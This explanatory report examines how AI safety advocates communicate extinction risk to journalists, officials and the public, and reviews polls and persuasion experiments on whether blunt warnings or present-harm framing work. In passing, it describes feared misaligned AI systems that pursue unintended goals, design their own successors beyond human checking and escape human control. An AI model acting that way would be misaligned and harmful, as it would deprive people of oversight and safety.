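# How AI safety advocates communicate with journalists and the public, and what it achieves

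## Who speaks, to whom, and how success is measured

AI safety advocates are people and organisations who argue in public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and that someone must act to prevent it. They fear that companies will build systems that are more capable than people and have goals their builders did not intend (misalignment), and that these systems will take over designing their successors faster than anyone can check the results. Such systems might kill everyone, or leave people alive with no say over their future. Either outcome falls under existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of damage from which humanity's prospects could never recover.

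Advocates disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that extinction will follow if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human minds in nearly every field. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, calls the risk from present models low but puts the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* repeats an estimate of 10–20%, with no timeframe, from the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

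### Speakers and audiences

Some speakers work at research institutes, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president is Nate Soares. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, combines research with advocacy and "field-building" (drawing new people into the subject), so the line between research institutes and campaign groups is blurry. Among the campaigners, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) organises open letters, and PauseAI wants a global treaty to pause development of the most capable systems.

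Another group works at AI companies, and ranges from chief executives to researchers who speak only as they leave. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions on its own, and Mrinank Sharma gave related reasons for leaving Anthropic in February 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI recalls. Employees have seen the work from inside, but they also belong to an industry that sells it. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes the sceptics' view that AI companies make their products look all-powerful by talking up the danger. That suspicion applies more to an executive who owns shares than to someone who has just quit. Academics such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, give the warnings scientific standing.

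These speakers address journalists, the general public, officials and possible recruits. They also reach the other three audiences through journalists, who decide which sentence of a long interview readers will see. The public matters to advocates mainly as voters. Officials (legislators, ministers, civil servants) can change the rules directly, and they are few enough that an advocate can spend a month on one office. Possible recruits might take up the work themselves as researchers, policy staff or organisers.

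Most messages aim at several audiences at once. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) lists getting everyone talking, not just policymakers and technical people, as a main goal of the book. The right measure of success depends on the intended audience. A lecture that brings three good engineers into the field has succeeded, even though no opinion poll could detect the effect, while a national television campaign with the same result has failed.

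### From the pause letter to the insiders' warnings

Advocates had made the argument for years before 2023, mostly to specialists. The events that later sections refer to most often are these:

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that gathered more than 30,000 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
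- 30 May 2023: CAIS released a one-sentence statement on extinction, signed by Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though by none of Meta's leaders, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out.
- 16 September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a large commercial publisher.
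- 28 July 2026: more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and other current and former researchers at AI companies publicly agreed with him.
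- November 2026: Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Survey researchers have reused this wording, which contains no policy demand. The preamble gives the statement two purposes, to make severe risks easier to talk about and to create common knowledge of how many experts take them seriously. With common knowledge, a worried scientist knows that colleagues are worried too, and that they know this about one another. Given these purposes, the number of laws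 passed would be a poor measure of the statement's success.

The CAIS sentence is an extinction warning, a message whose main claim is that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The pause letter begins with questions about propaganda and the automation of jobs, followed by questions about nonhuman minds that might replace people and the loss of control over civilisation. Propaganda and lost jobs are present harms, meaning damage that people can already observe or easily imagine. Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to put first, and two messages can express the same beliefs but frame them differently.

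Advocates tend to think that saying what they believe is also good publicity. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* observes this in both camps. Moderates think that caution preserves access to government and industry, while MIRI thinks that the public is tired of hedged language and would respond to a plain case. Since both camps are sincere, their sincerity doesn't show which is right about the audience.

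### Five outcomes

A message can have five outcomes, and people who report a success often leave unclear which one they mean.

1. People see it. The usual counts are views, sales and press mentions, such as the more than 170 million views that Understanding AI reports for Coxon's post. A view is a display on a screen, and one person can produce several.
2. It changes a belief. Someone now accepts a claim that they would otherwise have doubted or never considered. Agreement with a proposed law belongs here too: a respondent who tells a pollster that they favour a bill has expressed an opinion and done nothing further about it.
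3. It raises salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. A researcher can measure it by asking people to name the country's most important problem, or to rank a list.
4. It changes behaviour. A person writes to a legislator, gives money, votes differently or changes career.
5. It changes policy, in a government or inside a company.

Nearly every passenger on a bus might see a poster about testing smoke alarms, and most might accept that a dead battery can be fatal. Asked what worries them, they would still mention the rent or a sick parent long before the alarm, and only a few would go home and test it. Even if they all did, the town might have no rule that makes landlords fit alarms. A council could also pass that rule after a memo from one fire officer, with no passenger involved.

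Surveys on the CAIS sentence show a gap between believing that AI is a risk and treating it as a priority. In an earlier survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities put the sentence to a new sample, asked people to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 31.2% who disagreed. The most common theme, found in 36% of those comments, was that other problems, often climate change, matter more. Only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet. About 11% of the whole sample therefore disagreed because they thought other problems mattered more, and about 7% because they rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

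A "no" to the CAIS statement is hard to interpret. The statement combines a claim about danger with a claim about priority and a comparison with nuclear war, and several respondents objected to the comparison alone, which one thought "a little extreme". Rethink Priorities suggest that such people might still support action on AI, and that comparisons of this kind could provoke a backlash. The survey could not test whether dropping the comparison would win anyone over, because every respondent read the same statement. A "yes" is also hard to interpret, because people can agree that something should be a global priority and then never think about it again.

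People who believe AI is dangerous may not change their behaviour. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The essay concludes that the fear doesn't affect what people do, which the figures suggest but don't establish. The second figure covers only chatbot users, and a frightened person may keep using a chatbot because giving it up would change nothing. Such a person lacks efficacy, the belief that there is something one can do and that it would help.

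The pause letter is the clearest policy example. It had a huge list of signatories and a precise demand, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, the FLI co-founder who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected companies to stop. The letter therefore failed to achieve its stated demand but may have met its organiser's expectations. Goals written down beforehand are a better measure of success than goals recalled afterwards.

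### How researchers measure an effect

An advocate wants to know a message's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the message. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so each method relies on a substitute for that observation.

A randomised experiment comes closest to measuring what a message achieves. Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people and randomly assigns half to read an article about AI risk and the other half, the control group, to read one about gardening. Everyone then says whether they consider AI a serious danger. If 60% of the first group and 54% of the control group say yes, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and prior worry, apart from random variation, and statisticians can calculate how large that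 variation is likely to be. Here the standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40/1000 + 0.54 × 0.46/1000), or about 2.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. With only 100 people in each group, the interval would run from about −8 to 20 points, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the article had raised or lowered concern.

Such an experiment shows that a message can change people's answers. It doesn't measure whether anyone would have read the article without being paid, which is the first of the five outcomes. It also usually measures opinion minutes after reading, and effects on opinion tend to fade. To learn how much of the effect lasts, a researcher has to question both groups again after some weeks and assume that the people who drop out resemble those who stay.

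Randomisation doesn't remove demand effects either. These occur when respondents change their answers to fit what they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who has just read three pages on the dangers of AI can guess the hoped-for answer to "How worried are you about AI?" The gardening group gets no such hint, so the estimated effect includes any change the AI group made to please the researcher. Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding the purpose of the study, asking the question later in what looks like an unrelated survey, or offering respondents real money to keep or donate.

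A before-and-after survey asks the same people the same questions before and after they see a message, with no control group. It is cheap, and it can detect small shifts because it compares each person with themselves. But the result also includes the effect of anything else that happened in between. If an AI company discloses an accident that week, any change in opinion it causes will look like an effect of the video being studied. Demand effects are probably worse in this design, because people who are asked the same question twice can guess that someone is looking for a change. Self-selection also biases the result. People who chose to watch the video and stayed to fill in a second survey were probably easier to persuade than the average person, so a large shift among them doesn't predict how people who would have scrolled past would respond.

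Repeated polls, which put the same question to fresh samples of the population over months or years, are the best guide to whether the public as a whole has changed its views. They are a poor guide to why, because many things change between one poll and the next. They can show a change only if the question stays the same. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in May 2023 in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The YouGov figure for October 2025 was 53%. On 30 September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The fall to 53% and the rise to 73% don't show a trend, because the three polls asked different questions. The first was about a threat, the second about how likely destruction is, and the third about whether people feel concerned, which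 they can be even if they think the outcome improbable.

Self-reports are people's accounts of how they changed their minds, or organisations' accounts of their own influence. Sometimes they are the only evidence available, since only the person who changed careers can say what prompted it. But people remember such changes as neater than they were, and those who answer a survey about a programme's effect on them are mostly people it affected. Sales and signatures have a similar flaw. MIRI asked supporters to buy the book early, because first-week sales and pre-orders together decide best-seller status, and suggested buying extra copies as Christmas gifts. Some of the sales therefore came from people who already agreed.

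The Future of Life Institute's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credits the pause letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. It then lists what followed: a stricter draft AI law in the European Union, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These events did follow the letter, but an organisation can report events accurately and still be wrong about its influence on them. The EU had been working on its draft since 2021, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week before the letter, which by itself gave legislators a reason to hold hearings. The letter may well have hastened some of these events, but showing that would require evidence from inside the process, such as an official's account of what was on the agenda before the letter arrived.

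## Warning of extinction in plain words

From 2000 until about 2022, MIRI worked mainly on technical research into how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. It then made public communication and policy its top priority. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its staff had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve misalignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time. MIRI has explained at some length why it speaks the way it does.

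### The case for bluntness

Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, wrote the strategy that MIRI (2024) published that May. MIRI wants a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems. Duleba expects the usual legislative compromises to weaken a bill meant to keep humanity alive until it no longer does so. She thinks legislators will pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI will kill everyone, including their own children. By her argument, advocates who don't mention extinction leave out the only reason that could justify a shutdown.

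Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and to stay inside the Overton window, the range of ideas a politician can voice without seeming extreme. Duleba answers that many organisations already do this, even though plenty of their staff privately agree with MIRI, which leaves a gap for an organisation that speaks candidly. She also thinks that audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and notice when someone is manipulating them. Her most important reason is that a diluted message would not motivate action as drastic as MIRI demands. She concedes that MIRI may lose invitations in the short term, but says it keeps a reputation for straight talk. She adds that MIRI is new to this work and has very likely made some miscalculations.

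MIRI mainly wants to reach policymakers and their staff. It also wants to reach their advisers, especially those with a background in national security, and the general public, because elected officials want to please voters. It doesn't expect to convince a large majority of AI experts and doesn't think it has to. It still argues with technical readers, partly because only they can hold its reasoning to a high standard.

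Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which he wrote before the book came out, that listeners are good at reading social cues. They will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and widely shared concern. He uses "courage" to describe what people say rather than their tone, and grants that arrogance and overconfidence annoy people and can cause a backlash.

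PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* gives campaigners similar rules. They should avoid jargon, partly because many of the people they want to reach are not native English speakers. They should show that they are worried and angry, because seeing these emotions lets others feel them too. They should cite surveys of experts, because a listener's first reaction to such an extreme scenario is to dismiss it as crazy. PauseAI also rules out "tactical self-censorship", arguing that if every organisation hid its worry to protect its credibility, nobody would tell the truth. ControlAI, another campaign group, warns lawmakers about extinction directly in briefings.

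MIRI and PauseAI disagree about how much certainty to express. MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares insist that their prediction of extinction is not an exaggeration. PauseAI tells its campaigners not to say that AI will take over, because nobody can predict the future, and to argue instead that a significant chance of disaster is reason enough to act. This approach lets a speaker be blunt about the stakes without claiming that disaster is certain.

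### What the case assumes

The argument for honesty applies most strongly to people who expect extinction but tell legislators about something milder. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest remark was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. In reply, the official described a much bigger fear, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity in a process that might begin within three years. Soares has heard the objection that politicians say what their supporters want to hear, and a single dinner can't rule that out.

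Honest advocates can still describe the risk differently, because their estimates differ. Hubinger, who puts it above 10%, would misstate his own view if he said that everyone will die. A campaigner who worries about both deepfakes and extinction can also open with deepfakes without lying. Duleba's complaint is about people who worry about extinction but never mention it in public, and it seems fair.

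It is harder to judge whether softened messages produce softened policies. In the same MIRI essay, Soares discusses SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be far more explicit about extinction and to demand regulation that could avert it. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become law. Soares concluded the opposite. He pointed to Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who had described AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a favour to established tech companies, and took this as a sign that politicians had never understood the bill to be about extinction. He argues that listeners sense a mismatch between expecting everyone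 to die and asking for an annual report, and suspect another motive.

Soares admits that the episode couldn't settle the argument, because he and his friend each took it as support for what they already thought. The premise also depends on what an advocate wants. Someone who would be content with a testing law doesn't need a message strong enough to justify a global shutdown. MIRI itself makes a smaller request. It asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development if they later decide to.

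As evidence that people can take the truth, Soares cites the endorsements he and Yudkowsky collected for their book. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Almost everyone they reached through a distant personal connection also reacted well. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Famous people who received cold emails mostly didn't answer, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. The members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. Even so, the friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were changing their view of the Overton window, but wasn't sure a blunter bill would have been wiser. The endorsements show that some serious people will publicly support an extinction warning, but they are weak evidence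 of how ordinary people would react, and they don't address the charge that such warnings encourage violence.

MIRI's staff disagreed about how audiences respond. Howe recalls in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that senior colleagues knew the many ways clever people misread MIRI's arguments, while the newly hired writers had taught difficult ideas to more mainstream audiences. Each group doubted the other's approach. Duleba decided that this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. The team ran some quick message tests and she held long one-to-one conversations, which produced hypotheses that still needed testing.

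In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, after the book had come out, MIRI (2025) cited millions of views of interviews with the book's authors and members of Congress who said the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI also thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and it planned to hire someone to measure which arguments work. It had largely committed itself to blunt warnings before it had a way to check whether they work. By June 2026 the book was out in seven more languages and MIRI had started a news channel called AI StopWatch, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

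### A lecture at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a public lecture on the book's argument, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35, partly with counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience questioned him for another 13. Of roughly 180 people in the hall, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 answered one afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match 89 who answered both.

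The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

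| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean shift (points) | People × shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 | +180 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 | +310 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 | +96 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 | −40 |

The last column totals 546, and 546 ÷ 89 is about 6.1, which matches the overall figure allowing for rounding. The table leaves out one attendee who had heard nothing about the subject before, whose answer could change the mean by about a point at most. The moderately familiar group accounts for more than half of the total because it was twice as large as the group of near-newcomers.

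These shifts are coarser than they look, because choosing the next range up in the middle of the scale counts as 20 points. The near-newcomers' +12 amounts to nine of the 15 moving up by an average of one range. The experts' −4 comes from two people who chose roughly one range lower. Kestin and Soares rightly call the evidence for a downward trend among experts weak.

They also found that the groups had arrived with similar estimates. By the end of the evening, the people who knew least were more worried than the people who knew most. If people who have known the arguments for a long time are about as worried as the newcomers were before the lecture, some of the newcomers' added worry may fade as they read more. But newcomers who attend an evening lecture on extinction were probably more worried than most newcomers to begin with, which could hide a lasting effect of familiarity with the arguments.

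Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the paper and leads an organisation that campaigns for its conclusion. The study had no control group. The audience had chosen to attend a lecture on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of the matched respondents agreed with the CAIS sentence before the talk, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge a possible demand effect, which anonymity reduces but doesn't remove. The study supports only the narrow claim that interested people who know little about the subject tend to raise their estimates immediately after a capable advocate makes the case in person.

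### Articles, videos and written arguments

Older tests produced nearly the same figure with people who hadn't sought out the subject. Alexia Georgiadis ran ten online before-and-after surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know about threats to human survival. Participants read a news article or watched a video about AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

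Georgiadis also asked people, before and after they read an article or watched a video about AI, to list and rank the events that might end humanity. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. But someone who has just watched a video about AI can easily write "AI" without having been persuaded, and without a control group we can't tell how much of either result is a demand effect.

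The change was far smaller in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The research group surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, read and rated one of eleven arguments, then estimated the chance again. In the main round, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Twenty per cent of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. If 500 people split that way, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide roughly one time in fifteen.

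In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change. Many of those who lowered their estimates had called the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. These results don't prove, as people sometimes claim, that counterarguments reverse the average effect. The first round had only 40 respondents, and AI Impacts reports how many moved in each direction, not the average size of the change. A 21 to 7 split would happen by chance only about 1 time in 80, so something probably was pushing estimates down. But AI Impacts changed the survey between rounds rather than randomly assigning people to see counterarguments, so something else may explain the difference. At Harvard, Kestin raised counterarguments aloud and estimates still rose, perhaps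 because Soares was there to answer them.

The control argument casts more doubt on attempts to rank messages. AI Impacts told some respondents they would read a case for AI threatening humanity, then showed them a passage about AI's contribution to music production. The passage ranked third from the bottom in raising estimates of the risk and third from the top in how compelling people found it. With eleven arguments and 500 people, each argument had only about 45 readers, and AI Impacts itself calls the poll small and scrappy. Still, if a passage about music scores much like a real argument, much of what such surveys measure is noise.

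Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a much more impressive result. Wilson gave 100 people, including 20 friends and family, one of four short texts each, and 79% said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risk. Everyone read about AI danger, so there was no control group, and Wilson asked people whether their views had changed instead of measuring them before and after. The answer options also tilted the result, since three of the five were for more concern, one was for no change and one was for less. Someone choosing at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time. This design can't establish Wilson's conclusion that public opinion is "highly tractable".

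Communication researchers have run larger randomised experiments with news-style articles that stress either the benefits or the risks of AI, but these concern more ordinary risks and attitudes. Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), for example, compared risk and progress framing in two preregistered German experiments, the first with 862 participants. They studied how people judge AI as a source of scientific information, so their results don't show whether an extinction warning persuades people.

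### Citing the experts

PauseAI tells campaigners to defer to experts, and Soares suggests asking a sceptic what they think they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. But in AI Impacts' poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst of all, below the passage about music. A reader of the report suggested that many respondents had learned from it that experts were less worried than the respondents themselves. The argument described experts as putting "substantial credence", for instance 5%, on extinction, while respondents had started out with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%.

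A consensus message usually tells people what share of scientists accept a claim, such as the 97% who accept that humans are causing climate change. AI Impacts' argument gave a probability instead, so its failure doesn't show how a consensus message would do. In Wilson's pilot, the text about expert concern came second of the four, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

The larger difficulty is that experts don't agree that extinction is likely. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question much like theirs. The median answer was 5%, and a minority who gave much higher figures raised the mean to 16.2%. An advocate can truthfully say that many leading researchers take the risk seriously, but not that scientists expect AI to kill us. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many of its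 AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. That gives advocates a reason to discount the sceptics' estimates, but it also makes it odd for them to tell the public to trust the experts.

The public may not be inclined to defer to experts in any case. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans' negative perceptions of AI scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025. They also found that views of AI were less polarised by party than views of science in general or of climate science, so Republicans and Democrats may at least be similarly receptive to an expert's warning.

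### Why some people reject the claim

When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 why they disagreed with the CAIS sentence on extinction, few dismissed it as crazy talk, the reaction PauseAI expects. About ten of the 342 people who disagreed (2.9%) mentioned science fiction. The main objection was that other problems matter more, which younger respondents raised much more often (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%). Rethink Priorities found this age difference in an exploratory analysis and advises confirming it with a larger sample.

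Fewer respondents said that people would keep AI under control (8.8%), often arguing that a machine does only what its programmers tell it to, or mentioned AI's benefits (8.8%). Five per cent thought AI could not cause harm because it lacks feelings or consciousness. Advocates have standard replies to several of these points. PauseAI's guidance, for example, says that an AI needs no feelings to be dangerous. Such replies may not persuade people, as Rethink Priorities notes, because they may have thought of their reasons after forming their opinion.

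Some commenters rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction but still wanted someone to monitor it or feared its misuse by governments. A speaker who bluntly insists on extinction may lose them, even though they would support some of the same laws. Others saw no need to worry now because AI couldn't yet cause extinction. One complained that Siri couldn't take dictation reliably. Rethink Priorities suggests telling such people why preparations have to begin early, which doesn't require claiming that disaster is near. These comments date from the year GPT-4 came out, and AI's progress since then has weakened the "not yet" objection more than any other.

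### How long the effects last

The best evidence on how long persuasion lasts comes from *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), published on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex. About 3,600 of the blog's readers volunteered, and each read one of five essays, assigned almost at random by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI was a serious risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. On a scale from 1 to 10, concern about AI risk rose by half a point on average, and readers of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo. About 2,300 people came back a month later, and roughly two-thirds of the effect remained.

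The participants were fans of a blog that had discussed AI risk for years, and only about 2% had never heard of the debate. One commenter suspected that some of the change came from politeness towards a well-liked author. Readers with only a little familiarity moved by 0.8 points, which Alexander didn't consider clearly different from the rest. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the Harvard pattern, in which newcomers moved most.

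The Existential Risk Observatory didn't measure how long the effects lasted and relied on earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Kestin and Soares report no later survey of their audience. If the Harvard shift faded at the rate Alexander found, it would have shrunk from 6 points in March to 4 by mid-April.

No study here tests MIRI's claim that a blunt warning does more than a softened one. Testing it would require randomly assigning people to read the same case with either a warning that everyone will die or a warning of serious risks. Rethink Priorities proposed a similar test in 2023. Alexander found no significant difference between his four AI essays, and neither did Wilson between his four texts. The studies suggest that making the case at all shifts the average answer by a few points at most, but they don't settle which wording works best.

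People may also change their answers without changing anything else. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a long-time reader of the web forum LessWrong remembers finding an essay by Yudkowsky intellectually convincing in 2022 but doing little about it, because the danger didn't feel real. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* left this reader underwhelmed. Duleba had decided against building demonstrations of frightening AI, partly because she thought it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the most dangerous abilities. But for this reader, news of a lesser incident in 2026, involving a swarm of AI agents, made the risk feel real when the argument had not.

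## Starting from harms people already see

Some advocates who believe that AI could end humanity think it is a mistake to open with that risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI and tries to mobilise it; the think tank Centre for Future Generations; and the agency Blue State. They want governments to deal with catastrophic risk, and they think talking to the public about jobs and children is the way to achieve this.

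### The case for present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves. In the United States, both the technology lobby and the Trump administration favour faster AI development, and they think legislators will resist only if enough voters rank AI among the country's serious problems. Advocates therefore need to make AI a priority for voters, which three years of prominent extinction warnings have not done. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low level to a peak when CAIS released its statement in May 2023, and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November hardly affected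 them.

In the same survey, 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. In August 2025, newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose death led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them from near zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one part of a wider grievance about an economy and a technology that happen *to* them. Advocates can work with these concerns because they don't have to persuade parents to care about their children.

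The last step is to connect present harms back to catastrophe. A law passed in response to suicides linked to chatbots might require testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator with the staff and powers to audit a companion chatbot has some of what it needs to audit a dangerous model. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security became a single political cause, "the environment", though they call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology entrepreneur, adds a British example. The death of Molly Russell, whose father blamed the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her, helped to bring about the Online Safety Act, which the government has since extended to AI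 chatbots.

### Three psychological premises

Trippenbach and colleagues also explain why extinction warnings fail, with three claims about human psychology.

The first is that people avoid reminders of death. It draws on terror management theory, which holds that knowing we will die makes us anxious, and that we protect ourselves by clinging harder to our self-esteem and our existing view of the world. On this account, someone who hears "everyone dies" becomes defensive and dismisses the message. In a classic 1994 experiment on the theory, researchers asked some of their American participants to reflect on their own death, then had all of them judge two essay writers, one for the United States and one against. Those who had thought about death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly than the others did.

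*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes an attempt to repeat that experiment with more than 2,200 participants in 21 American laboratories. About half the laboratories designed their own version from the published article. The others followed a procedure that several of the original authors had helped to refine, in case the effect depended on know-how missing from the article. Neither group found the effect. Klein and colleagues point out that a failed replication doesn't prove an effect is unreal, and that this one might appear only in certain political climates. They collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original authors had objected to the timing. But Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) analysed the data in many ways in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, and most of the analyses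 gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports a separate failed attempt, with 101 people in Norway and 784 online in the United States.

The evidence is stronger for the part of the theory that says reminders of death make death-related thoughts come to mind more easily. *Registered Replication Report*, which covers 22 laboratories in 11 countries and 3,447 people, confirmed this effect. But the argument about AI also requires those thoughts to make people reject the message.

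The paper's own evidence doesn't fit the premise well either. Messages about children performed strongly in its message test, and people in its focus groups kept connecting that theme with two teenagers who had killed themselves. Messages about weapons of mass destruction beat messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as an example of successful mobilisation. They say the danger felt personal because its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions had lived through the Second World War. That may be right, but memories of bombing would also have made viewers think more about death, which should have put them off if the first premise is correct.

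The second premise is that people underestimate exponential growth. In the old story of the chessboard, a ruler agrees to give one grain for the first square, two for the second, four for the third and so on. The 32nd square requires about two billion grains and the 64th about nine billion billion. Experiments have found that people who see the first few terms of such a series guess far too low for the later ones, even when they are educated and know about the bias. Trippenbach and colleagues think this explains why *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, seems unrealistic to readers.

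The bias is real, but nobody has shown that it is why people reject extinction warnings. A speaker can warn that companies are building machines they may be unable to control without mentioning how fast AI is improving. The bias also weakens predictions of mass unemployment, because someone who underestimates how fast AI is improving will underestimate how soon it could do their job. It is a reason to talk about damage that has already happened, which fits a common objection in the Rethink Priorities survey, that AI was not a threat *yet*.

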